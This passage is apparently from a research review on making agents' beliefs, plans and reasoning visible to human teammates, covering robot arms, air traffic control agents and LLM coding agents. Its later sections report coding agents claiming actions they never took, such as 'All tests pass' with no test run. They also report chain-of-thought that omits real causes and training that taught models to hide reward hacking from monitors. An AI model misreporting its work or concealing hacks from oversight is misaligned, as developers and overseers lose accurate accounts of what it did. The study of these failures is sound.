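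Those last figures may overstate how well the method works. If the robot was nearly always right, a person who simply assumed it had understood would name their own target and usually be correct. To tell whether people were reading the robot's belief or just assuming it was right, the study would need trials in which the robot was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test such trials directly, and they warn that clear, forceful assistance could make a wrong belief harder to ignore as well as easier to see.

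Fifteen people also used a real arm, and legible motion reduced their effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, the reduced effort is probably worth the extra time. In the simulation, some people found the stronger version too assertive and preferred the milder one.

### The worker and the fetcher

A display can also show what the agent thinks the person wants when there is not much to correct. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, built a game in which a person plays a worker who walks across a grid to one of four numbered stations. A program plays a fetcher, which has to bring the right tool to that station but is not told which one it is. The score is the number of steps until the fetcher joins the worker there, so it depends on how directly the worker walks and how early the route reveals the goal.

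Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher updates its belief by multiplying that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaling all four probabilities to add up to 100%. Once a station passes 95%, the fetcher treats it as the goal. If several stations tie for the highest probability, the fetcher moves in a direction that suits all of them, or waits if there is none.

Suppose that the stations are in the four corners of the grid and the worker is heading for the top right.

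| Worker's move | Top right | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Right | 47.6% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| Up | 90.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Right | just over 95% | 0.2% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |

After the first move, the fetcher can already head right if both likely tools are in that direction, and after the third move it commits to a tool.

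Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people online and analysed the results of 279. One group never saw the fetcher's belief about which stations were still possible, a second always saw it, and a third could see it by clicking a button. Everyone played four layouts of increasing difficulty three times each.

The displays had no measurable effect on performance (p = 0.965) or on the time people took (p = 0.928). These high p-values do not prove that there was no effect, but a moderate one would probably have shown up in groups of this size. Satisfaction (p = 0.11) and workload did not differ significantly either. In the group with the button, people who used it more were neither more satisfied nor better at the game.

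The paper's subtitle nevertheless claims that sharing beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception", based on the players' written comments. Amitai and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find themes in the comments and differences between the groups, and the first author reviewed the output. By this count, 36% of the group without a display were confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw its belief described deliberate efforts to influence it. These are different themes, so the percentages do not show that either was more common in one group than in the other. A language model told to find differences will also tend to find some. Two people coding the comments without knowing which group had written them would have provided much better evidence. The satisfaction scores are therefore more reliable than this analysis of the comments.

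### More trust without a better score

Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies as showing the same gap between how teamwork feels and how well it goes. One that does show this gap is *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), in which 60 people played a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each person shared a kitchen with a program, and together they cooked as many recipes as they could in 50 seconds. Half of the players could see the program's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movements.

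| Measure | Effect of showing intentions | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program | Higher | 0.028 |
| Program's perceived contribution | Higher | 0.019 |
| Perceived fluency of the teamwork | Slightly higher, not significant | 0.056 |
| Keys pressed by the player | Fewer | 0.046 |
| Score | No significant difference | 0.370 |

Players who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot. Le Guillou and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, which is plausible. But the extra trust did not come from better results. The display raised the program's perceived contribution more than its actual one, and across all players, those who gave the program more credit tended to score lower. They may have left too much to it, or weaker players may simply have done less of the cooking themselves.

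The other study is Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, which Amitai and colleagues cite in a later journal version. Twelve experts used four interfaces to control a two-armed robot in another room. Six had experience with bomb disposal and six had operated robots in a major competition. Their tasks included opening a cabinet and pressing a button inside it. Two interfaces copied the operator's hand movements directly. With the third, the operator chose where the robot's hands should go, and the robot worked out a plan and showed an animation of it for approval. The fourth worked the same way, but the robot also suggested the next step.

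With the suggestions, the experts were significantly faster than with the third interface (p < 0.0001) and about as fast as with direct control. They also had fewer collisions than with any other interface. The effect on trust is harder to determine, because "trustworthy" was one of three items on a scale that also covered intelligence and commitment to the task. The competition operators rated the robot higher on this scale with suggestions than without them, but the bomb-disposal group showed no significant difference (p = 0.80). More importantly, the third and fourth interfaces both previewed the robot's plan, so comparing them tests the value of a good suggestion and provides almost no evidence about sharing intentions.

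In both studies, people saw what the machine was about to do but not what it thought they wanted. An *Overcooked* player can see whether the program carries out its intention, but can't tell on sight whether the intention is a good one.

### Why one display helped and the other did not

The arm and the fetcher both displayed a guess about the person's goal, but only the arm's guess was likely to need correcting. The fetcher's rule lowers the probability of a station only when the worker moves away from it. If the worker never moves away from the true station, the fetcher may stay undecided for a while, but it cannot become confident of the wrong one. The arm guessed from joystick movements and a camera image showing several objects, and it could settle on the wrong object. Displaying a robot's guess to expose errors is of little use when the robot rarely makes them.

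Players could also work out much of the fetcher's belief without a display. That belief depended entirely on their own moves, and the fetcher's steps and pauses showed roughly how far it had got in inferring their goal. About 65% of players noted that it followed the worker's direction. Even in the group without a display, 40% said that they tried to signal their goal early, so they were producing legible motion unprompted. The arm's movement revealed far less about the robot's belief, because it combined the robot's command with the user's. A user who saw the arm drift to the right would have to subtract their own push before inferring anything from it.

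In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) propose a related rule: people can infer an agent's intent from minimal cues in familiar tasks but need more explicit information in unfamiliar ones. A grid with four stations becomes familiar quickly, especially when people play each layout three times.

The two results may also differ because Belsare and colleagues measured how often the robot's guess was right and how often it changed, while Amitai and colleagues counted steps and minutes. A display could well improve the guess without saving time, as the slower but less tiring movements of Liu and colleagues' arm suggest. The results might have looked more alike if Amitai and colleagues had recorded how soon the fetcher identified the station, or if Belsare and colleagues had recorded how long the sorting took.

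## Air traffic controllers judging an agent's displayed plans

Air traffic controllers can judge an agent's plan because they make such plans every working day, much as the user of a robot arm can spot a wrong guess because they know which object they want. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, Rouncefield and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic and commented on displays of what the agents were doing and why. They found the displays somewhat helpful, but their trust also depended on whether the agents seemed to direct traffic competently.

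The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts are working on the project. They hope that agents will eventually advise controllers as traffic grows, but so far the agents have worked only in simulation.

UK airspace consists of blocks called sectors, and one controller normally directs all the aircraft in a sector. The controller gives instructions, known as clearances, to climb, descend or turn. In the fictional sector that NATS uses for training, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Each aircraft must also leave at a level agreed for entry to the next sector.

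### Hawk and Falcon

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents. One of them, Hawk, follows rules its developers drew from interviews with controllers, discussions with instructors and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. Hawk plans only the next instruction.

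Falcon plans routes for all the aircraft together. It represents each route as a series of points, each with a height. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the points and heights, looking for routes that keep the aircraft apart and bring each one to its agreed exit as efficiently as possible.

Neither agent is a BDI program. Hawk's rules somewhat resemble a plan library, since each applies only in certain situations. Falcon's planned routes are closer to intentions, but an optimiser may replace a route whenever it finds a better one, while a BDI agent tends to keep its intentions. The study is therefore evidence about displaying plans and reasons in general, and only indirectly about BDI agents.

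### Reasons in the controllers' own terms

One way to make an agent transparent is to have it always show which aircraft it is taking into account when it recommends a clearance, and why. Procter gives this example from the project in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026). This could help in a case that Carvell and colleagues use to illustrate good controlling. One aircraft, BAW123, cannot climb because another, AEU666, is in the way. If AEU666 turns to pass behind, BAW123 can climb. A display that marked AEU666 as relevant would show the controller why BAW123 was still low.

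Such a display gives reasons in terms controllers already use. Trainees learn to spot aircraft that will come into conflict and to plan around them. Falcon's algorithm works with scores for candidate routes, which would mean very little to someone with a few seconds to decide. Stuff also reports that one controller told Procter an agent making suggestions was an interesting idea "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

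This kind of display requires some translation of the agent's reasoning. Because Falcon plans for all the aircraft at once, almost any of them could affect a given route. Someone has to decide how much influence makes an aircraft "relevant", and the display could mark the wrong aircraft even if the plan were fine. Hawk's rules are probably easier to translate because they draw on controllers' own reasoning.

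*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes Bluebird's simulator, in which the agents ran. The simulator has a radar display and digital flight strips like those in real operations rooms, and controllers can replay a run or take over individual aircraft. They can also inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres and routes, if the agent supplies them. Pepper and colleagues note that numerical scores do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions are appropriate, so they also want controllers' opinions.

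Procter and colleagues collected controllers' opinions of the agents by having them observe simulated exercises. They found that showing how an agent made its decisions was essential for trust, but that controllers also had to be able to understand what they were shown during live operations. The results are preliminary and qualitative. Unlike the military experiments, the study did not measure how often people accepted good plans or rejected bad ones. Controllers who are only watching a simulation can also probably examine a display more closely than they could on a busy shift.

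### Mistakes a controller might catch

An agent might keep an aircraft low because of another aircraft that should have no bearing on the decision. Controllers would find this mistake hard to see from the instructions alone, because the low aircraft looks the same on radar whether or not the reason is good. If the display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, controllers could check that judgment against the traffic. Students in the vehicle experiments often accepted bad advice even when the mistake was on the screen, but experienced controllers might be better at catching it.

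An agent could also turn an aircraft off its planned route and never send it back. When a controller gives an aircraft a heading to avoid other traffic, it stays on that heading until the controller tells it to resume its route. A controller who watches an agent turn an aircraft will expect this second instruction once the traffic has passed. Leaving the aircraft on the heading would be poor controlling, though not necessarily dangerous.

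Only someone who knows what should happen next can notice such an omission. Falcon's planned routes would at least show whether an aircraft was going to turn back, whereas a controller using Hawk would have to wait to find out.

Omissions could be a particular problem when people and agents work together. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) consider two possible arrangements in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. In one, the agent runs the sector and the controller steps in if a proposed action seems wrong. In the other, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. In both, the controller responds to what the agent proposes, so they could easily miss an instruction it never proposes.

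Carvell and colleagues explain that examiners are unlikely to fail a human trainee for a small, isolated error, but may do so for a clear pattern of errors.

Controllers might well judge an agent in the same way, although they readily use tools they know are often wrong. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations of two UK operations rooms and discussions with 12 controllers. One controller described a tool that warned of possible conflicts when an aircraft was due to climb. He or she said at least half of the conflicts were not real, so controllers had to get good at recognizing the false warnings. Another said a tool was right about 90% of the time, and knew from experience when to be careful with it.

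Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours", and conclude that a tool does not have to be perfect to be useful. Trust contours are close to what Lee and See mean by resolution and specificity. Ben knew the diagnostic agent's trust contours, since he trusted it on routine faults but not on unusual ones.

Controllers would probably find an agent's repeated failures harder to tolerate than repeated false warnings, because a false warning takes some of their attention, whereas a bad instruction moves an aircraft. Controllers also learn about their tools through everyday use and by swapping tips with colleagues, but the people watching Hawk and Falcon had no such history with them. With more experience, controllers might learn when an agent was likely to fail and work around it, or they might decide it was not worth the trouble.

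### Reading a plan into Hawk's behaviour

Controllers can probably follow Hawk's actions more easily than Falcon's, even without a long plan on display, because Hawk behaves much as they learn to. Carvell and colleagues report that Hawk's solutions are more recognisable, while Falcon tends to seek highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable behaviour. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe this as a general problem with optimisation. Optimised routes can meet every mathematical requirement but still look "erratic or robotic" to controllers, because preferences for tidy headings or standard traffic flows are hard to express in an objective function. Even with Falcon's full plan on display, a controller may therefore not understand why an aircraft should fly that route.

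People often attribute intentions to machines that behave sensibly, and so do professional assessors. After one of Hawk's exams, the assessor wrote that "forward planning was taking place", citing aircraft that had moved into position early. Hawk's developers had changed its rules so that it detected conflicts sooner and positioned aircraft in advance. The improvement was real and deserves credit in an exam that grades behaviour.

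A plan inferred from behaviour could mislead a controller about what Hawk will do next. A human controller who turns an aircraft away from its route normally intends to turn it back, and keeps that intention while dealing with other traffic. Hawk stores no such intention, so the aircraft turns back only if a rule later produces that instruction. If the rules were good, a controller who assumed that Hawk planned to turn the aircraft back would usually predict its actions correctly, but would have no warning of the cases where it would not turn back.

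### Keeping aircraft apart is not enough

Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on exams from a five-month course that NATS gives all its new trainees. Each agent ran three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen, while an instructor watched and wrote a report on each. A certified assessor then graded four skills. The test did not cover radio communication or human factors, such as resilience after mistakes.

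| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill, so neither agent passed. Limited computing speed may have contributed to the early results. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning. A controller viewing its plan would want to know how far ahead it had planned, since a route with no conflicts in the next few minutes may still lead to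 one later.

The safety grades seem odd given the assessor's comments. Falcon had not let any aircraft come too close together, and the assessor commented that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. In the same comment, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation, which is a stricter standard than maintaining it.

Suppose one aircraft is climbing through the level of another, and they are on course to pass 6 miles apart. If they do, the controller has maintained separation but not ensured it, because a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could have brought them closer than the 5-mile minimum. The controller can ensure separation by stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which keeps the two safely apart even if neither receives another instruction. Trainees learn from the start to ensure separation.

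A controller may therefore have good reason not to trust an agent even if it keeps every aircraft apart and displays its plan accurately. The display may show exactly what is wrong with the plan. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which describes the MAHALO project, uses the term "Peculiar AI" for a system that does something strange for reasons the controller understands. Better explanations will not help such a system much if the controller disagrees with those reasons.

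Controllers have standards besides safety. Procter and Rouncefield list orderliness (giving few instructions) and expeditiousness (getting aircraft through the sector quickly). Handing an aircraft to the next sector differently than agreed also counts as bad controlling. In January 2025, Hawk failed three times to get aircraft to their agreed exit levels, but in August every aircraft reached its level.

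Professional standards vary somewhat among controllers. Procter and Rouncefield found that different watches, the groups of controllers who share a shift pattern, use their tools and airspace differently. To see whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, well above chance but short of full agreement. Instructors agreed as much about agents as about trainees, so an agent's unfamiliar style does not seem to make it harder to grade.

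Passing the exam would matter to colleagues too, because controllers can rely on the training and tests that qualified someone they hardly know. Procter and Rouncefield call this institutional trust. Hawk and Falcon did not yet have the qualification it depends on. Even with a newly qualified colleague, controllers work more formally and make their own intentions more explicit than with colleagues they know well, with whom they take more shortcuts.

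People also need to maintain their professional judgement if they are to check agents with it. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield cite warnings that controllers who only supervise an agent could lose their skills, and suggest that they keep doing some of the controlling themselves. Otherwise they might eventually fail to notice that an aircraft should have turned back.

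### A plan library for air traffic control

Mallard, the newer Bluebird agent that Kent and colleagues describe, comes closer to a BDI design. It has a library of standard strategies for resolving conflicts, such as sending one aircraft below the other. Each planned action has a condition that triggers it and another that marks its completion. A display could therefore show when an instruction is due to end. The beer robot's stored intentions do not include this information.

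Mallard simulates the whole sector before it adopts a strategy. The simulation covers wind changes, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact, so it tests something much closer to ensured separation. Controllers who went through examples with the researchers said its logic broadly resembled their own, but Mallard has not yet taken the full set of exams.

Kent and colleagues propose a detailed display for training and review, in which controllers can replay each conflict and see which strategy Mallard chose. On duty, controllers would see mainly the planned routes, the coming clearances and any conflicts, with the reasoning available on request. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers. The simpler display would take less attention during a busy shift, but it could also hide a mistake about which aircraft are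 relevant until a controller asked for the reasoning.

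## Language-model agents that write their own plans and reports

The routes on a Mallard display come from the same program that chooses the agent's instructions. Coding agents, now among the most widely used autonomous teammates, report their work differently. A developer asks for a bug fix, leaves the agent to work, and returns to a message about what it changed and whether the tests pass. The agent runs on a language model, a program that generates text, and the message is part of the text it generates.

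The model acts by generating tool calls, which are short requests such as "read this file" or "run this command". An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, executes and records each call. The scaffold's log is as good a record of the agent's actions as the beer robot's log, but it contains no reasons. When the beer robot ordered beer, the program that selected the plan also recorded the selection. A scaffold can't do this because the choice happens in the arithmetic inside the model, so the only reasons in words are the ones the model generates.

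A language-model agent's written plan can affect what it does next, because the model takes its own earlier text as input when it generates more. A written plan to run the tests probably makes a call to the test program more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. The model can generate "next, I'll run the tests" and then go straight to the summary, whereas a Jason agent whose plan includes a step for ordering beer places the order when it reaches that step. Researchers have to measure how well a language-model agent's account matches its behaviour, because they can't determine this by reading the code.

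### Three records of a coding session

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code. A session can leave a plan stated by the agent, a log of its tool calls, and a final message to the developer, which serves as the agent's report. To compare the three, they reduced each to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing. A smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the planned steps and the claims from the agents' prose.

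On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. This share is low mostly because reports had far fewer claims than sessions had actions, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A claim like "I updated all the handlers" would count as one action even if it summed up twenty edits. The median report had four claims and the median session had 59 actions, so four claims could cover at most 6.8% of the actions. The average is higher because some sessions were very short.

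Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types. The lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Length limits this score too. A list of four actions that were all correct would score only

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13$$

against a log of 59.

An agent's report to a developer should include everything important, but it doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. About 0.3% of the actions in the study looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of these actions that reports mentioned would be a more useful figure than the share of all actions mentioned.

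More worryingly, the reports looked much the same whether or not the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. Nearly all reports leave out many actions, so a developer can't treat omissions as a warning sign.

### Measuring whether reports follow the plan

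Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, but this figure is fairly rough. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the agent's text, and a step the agent never planned can easily count as abandoned. On the other hand, the comparison used only types of action, so a plan to edit one file would count as carried out if the agent edited a different one.

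An agent can be right to abandon a planned step, as Rosie was when it dropped its plan to replace the tube. In the coding sessions, departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later had to change the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich focused more on the reports agents write after departing from their plans. They defined two measures. Let *P* be the plan, *L* the log and *R* the report, each as a sequence of action types. LCS (longest common subsequence) is the largest number of steps that appear in both sequences in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Vertical bars denote the length of a sequence.

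$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|}$$

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{LCS(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R, L)}{|R|}$$

Divergence is zero if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. Repair is positive if the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. The name "repair" comes from the idea that the report smooths over the agent's departure from the plan, as people may also do when they describe what they did.

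Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, change a handler and run the tests (read, write, execute). At the end it reports, "I changed the handler and ran the tests" (write, execute). The table gives the two measures for three possible logs.

| What the agent did | Divergence | Match with plan | Match with log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, read, write, execute | 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| Read, read, write, write | 1/3 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
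| Read, execute, write | 1/3 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the report is false because the agent never ran the tests. In the third row, the agent ran the tests first, perhaps to reproduce the bug, and then changed the handler. Both claims in that report are true, but they follow the order of the plan, so a reader might wrongly assume the tests checked the change. The repair score is the same in both cases, so a report with a positive score isn't necessarily false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make the same point about their results.

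Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. Reports therefore did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair scores rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents abandon it.

Part of this correlation is built into the measures. If divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in the right order. Anything the report has in common with the plan it must then also have in common with the log, so repair cannot be positive. The argument extends to other values. If the log fails to match *k* of the planned steps, removing at most *k* steps from what the report and the plan share leaves a sequence that the report and the log share. Since *k* is divergence times the length of the plan,

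$$\text{Repair} \le \text{Divergence} \times \frac{|P|}{|R|}$$

With a median of six planned steps and four claims, the ceiling on repair is typically about 1.5 times the divergence. Because this ceiling rises from zero as divergence increases, repair would probably increase too, even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked that the lengths of the three sequences did not explain the correlation, but this does not remove the ceiling. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and measure how much of the correlation remained. Without that check, the drift towards the plan is plausible but not established.

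### "All tests pass"

The individual cases are more convincing than the averages. These examples come from a sample of claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared with the logs by hand.

| Claim in the report | What the agent did | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Read files and searched their text, but never ran a test | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edited files and checked their status, but never pushed | No |
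| "Created PR #117." | Looked at an automated build and its configuration, but never created a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | Merged, edited, committed and pushed | Yes |

An unsupported claim may occasionally be true, because someone could have run the tests or pushed the changes outside the session. But the agent had no record of that, and a developer who reads "All tests pass" will naturally assume that the agent ran them. The unmanned aircraft's display had a milder version of this problem, since "success" there meant only that the aircraft had carried out all the steps in its plan.

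Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to find out how common such claims are by having a language model check the ones that simple matching rules could not classify. To validate the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its results.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human reader agreed on 55 of 99 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, as it accepted 37 claims that the human reader rejected. Overall, the model found that 35.3% of claims lacked support, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from that figure and suspect that the true rate is higher. The hand-checked sample can't be used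 to estimate the true rate either, because it contains only the claims that were hard to match.

This failure matters beyond the one study because using a second model to check unreliable summaries is an obvious solution, and here the second model was far too lenient.

Developers themselves don't check very thoroughly, according to the studies that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, who described spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. Catalan and colleagues watched four software engineers work with a coding assistant and found that they paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found raw logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence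 more than their accuracy, a result also seen with the military displays.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should treat claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. It can link "I edited the handler" to the tool call that made the edit. For "All tests pass", it should link to the call that ran the tests, and flag the claim if there was no such call. This seems like the best idea in the paper, because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty or on anyone's skill at reading logs, and an ordinary program could handle the common cases.

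### Evidence that written reasoning leaves out causes

A summary describes what an agent did. To learn why it acted, a developer might look at its chain of thought, the text that many models generate before they answer or act. This text often reads like a person thinking aloud, with beliefs, plans and changes of mind. Displaying it would be very informative if it matched what caused the action.

Researchers have often tested whether a model's chain of thought shows what led to its answer by planting a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C." They look for cases in which the model changes its answer to C, evidently because of the hint, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which reviews this research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the rest,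 the models justified the answer without mentioning the hint. The same review describes models that make a mistake partway through a calculation and still give the right answer without correcting the mistake in the text, so something other than the written steps must have produced the answer.

These are 2025 models, and a planted hint is an artificial situation, but researchers have found similar problems without one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and support each answer with reasoning. Its own method is to change parts of ordinary questions and check whether the answer changes. This exposed more cases in which the reasoning gave the wrong cause. In others, the reasoning stated nothing false, but nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

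A model's descriptions of its own condition may also be unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested statements such as "I'm uncertain". The models' reports about themselves changed when the researchers framed the situation differently, even though the models' working state stayed the same. A screen that presented such a statement as the agent's belief about itself would be showing, at least partly, an effect of the wording.

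### Evidence that written reasoning is informative

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any explanation in ordinary language compresses what happened, so it leaves out some influences. The coffee agent's short answers, for example, were designed to leave out several true reasons.

This objection is fair, but its force depends on what the chain of thought leaves out. If a model chose C because of the hint, a chain of thought that omits the hint is not much use to a developer who wants to know why, whatever the fault is called. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses research that separates faithfulness from ease of monitoring, because models could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if they left out key factors.

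A better question might be whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the first model's answer depended on age, a faithful explanation should help the second model when the new patient is older.

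Mayne and colleagues express the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Averaged over five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model's own workings and are not just plausible stories that any capable model could produce. The conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues used chains of thought in place of the explanations meant for users.

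The same study found explanations that misled every predictor, in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

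The stated principle is a valuing, like the coffee agent's preference for kitchen coffee, and people find valuings especially persuasive. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The second answer shows that the principle did not drive the choice, or at least not by itself.

Mayne and colleagues used short questions with two possible answers, and had other models rather than people make the predictions. Their result may not apply to coding agents, which make hundreds of choices in a session. It is still the strongest evidence that a model's account of itself is worth reading, and it shows roughly how far to trust that account.

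### Easy questions and hard ones

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if fidelity depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what two large models wrote with what was happening inside them. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs. They also cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer at once. Another language model read the partial reasoning and judged whether it had reached an answer.

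On easier questions, which mostly required recalling facts, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the beginning, long before the text gave it. The model kept generating what looked like deliberation after its answer was more or less settled, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together, which suggests that the model worked out the answer as it wrote.

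The measure of mismatch was how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the text, with zero meaning that they rose together.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The probe shows that someone could predict the answer from the activations, but the rest of the reasoning may still have had an effect.

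Passages in which the text backtracked or announced a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large internal shifts, so they are some evidence that such shifts occurred. But Boppana and colleagues could not consistently show that the written change of mind and the internal shift happened at the same time.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and observes whether they affect what follows. It too finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar results, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

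If this is right, a developer should trust the notes a coding agent writes while working on a difficult problem more than its closing summary, because the agent may need the notes to find the bug but can write "All tests pass" without working anything out.

### How training can hide the reasons

A model's reasoning may stop being informative if training interferes with it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that reading a model's reasoning can expose far more reward hacking than looking at its actions and outputs alone. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training through a shortcut that doesn't do the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

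In October 2026 Google published evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the model's safety work, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

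| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Suppose a batch of work at the start contained 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, meaning that a reader of the reasoning would miss them. If hacking rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, a batch of the same size at the end would contain 126 hacks, 46 of them silent, roughly four times as many as at the start.

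Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a single small run.

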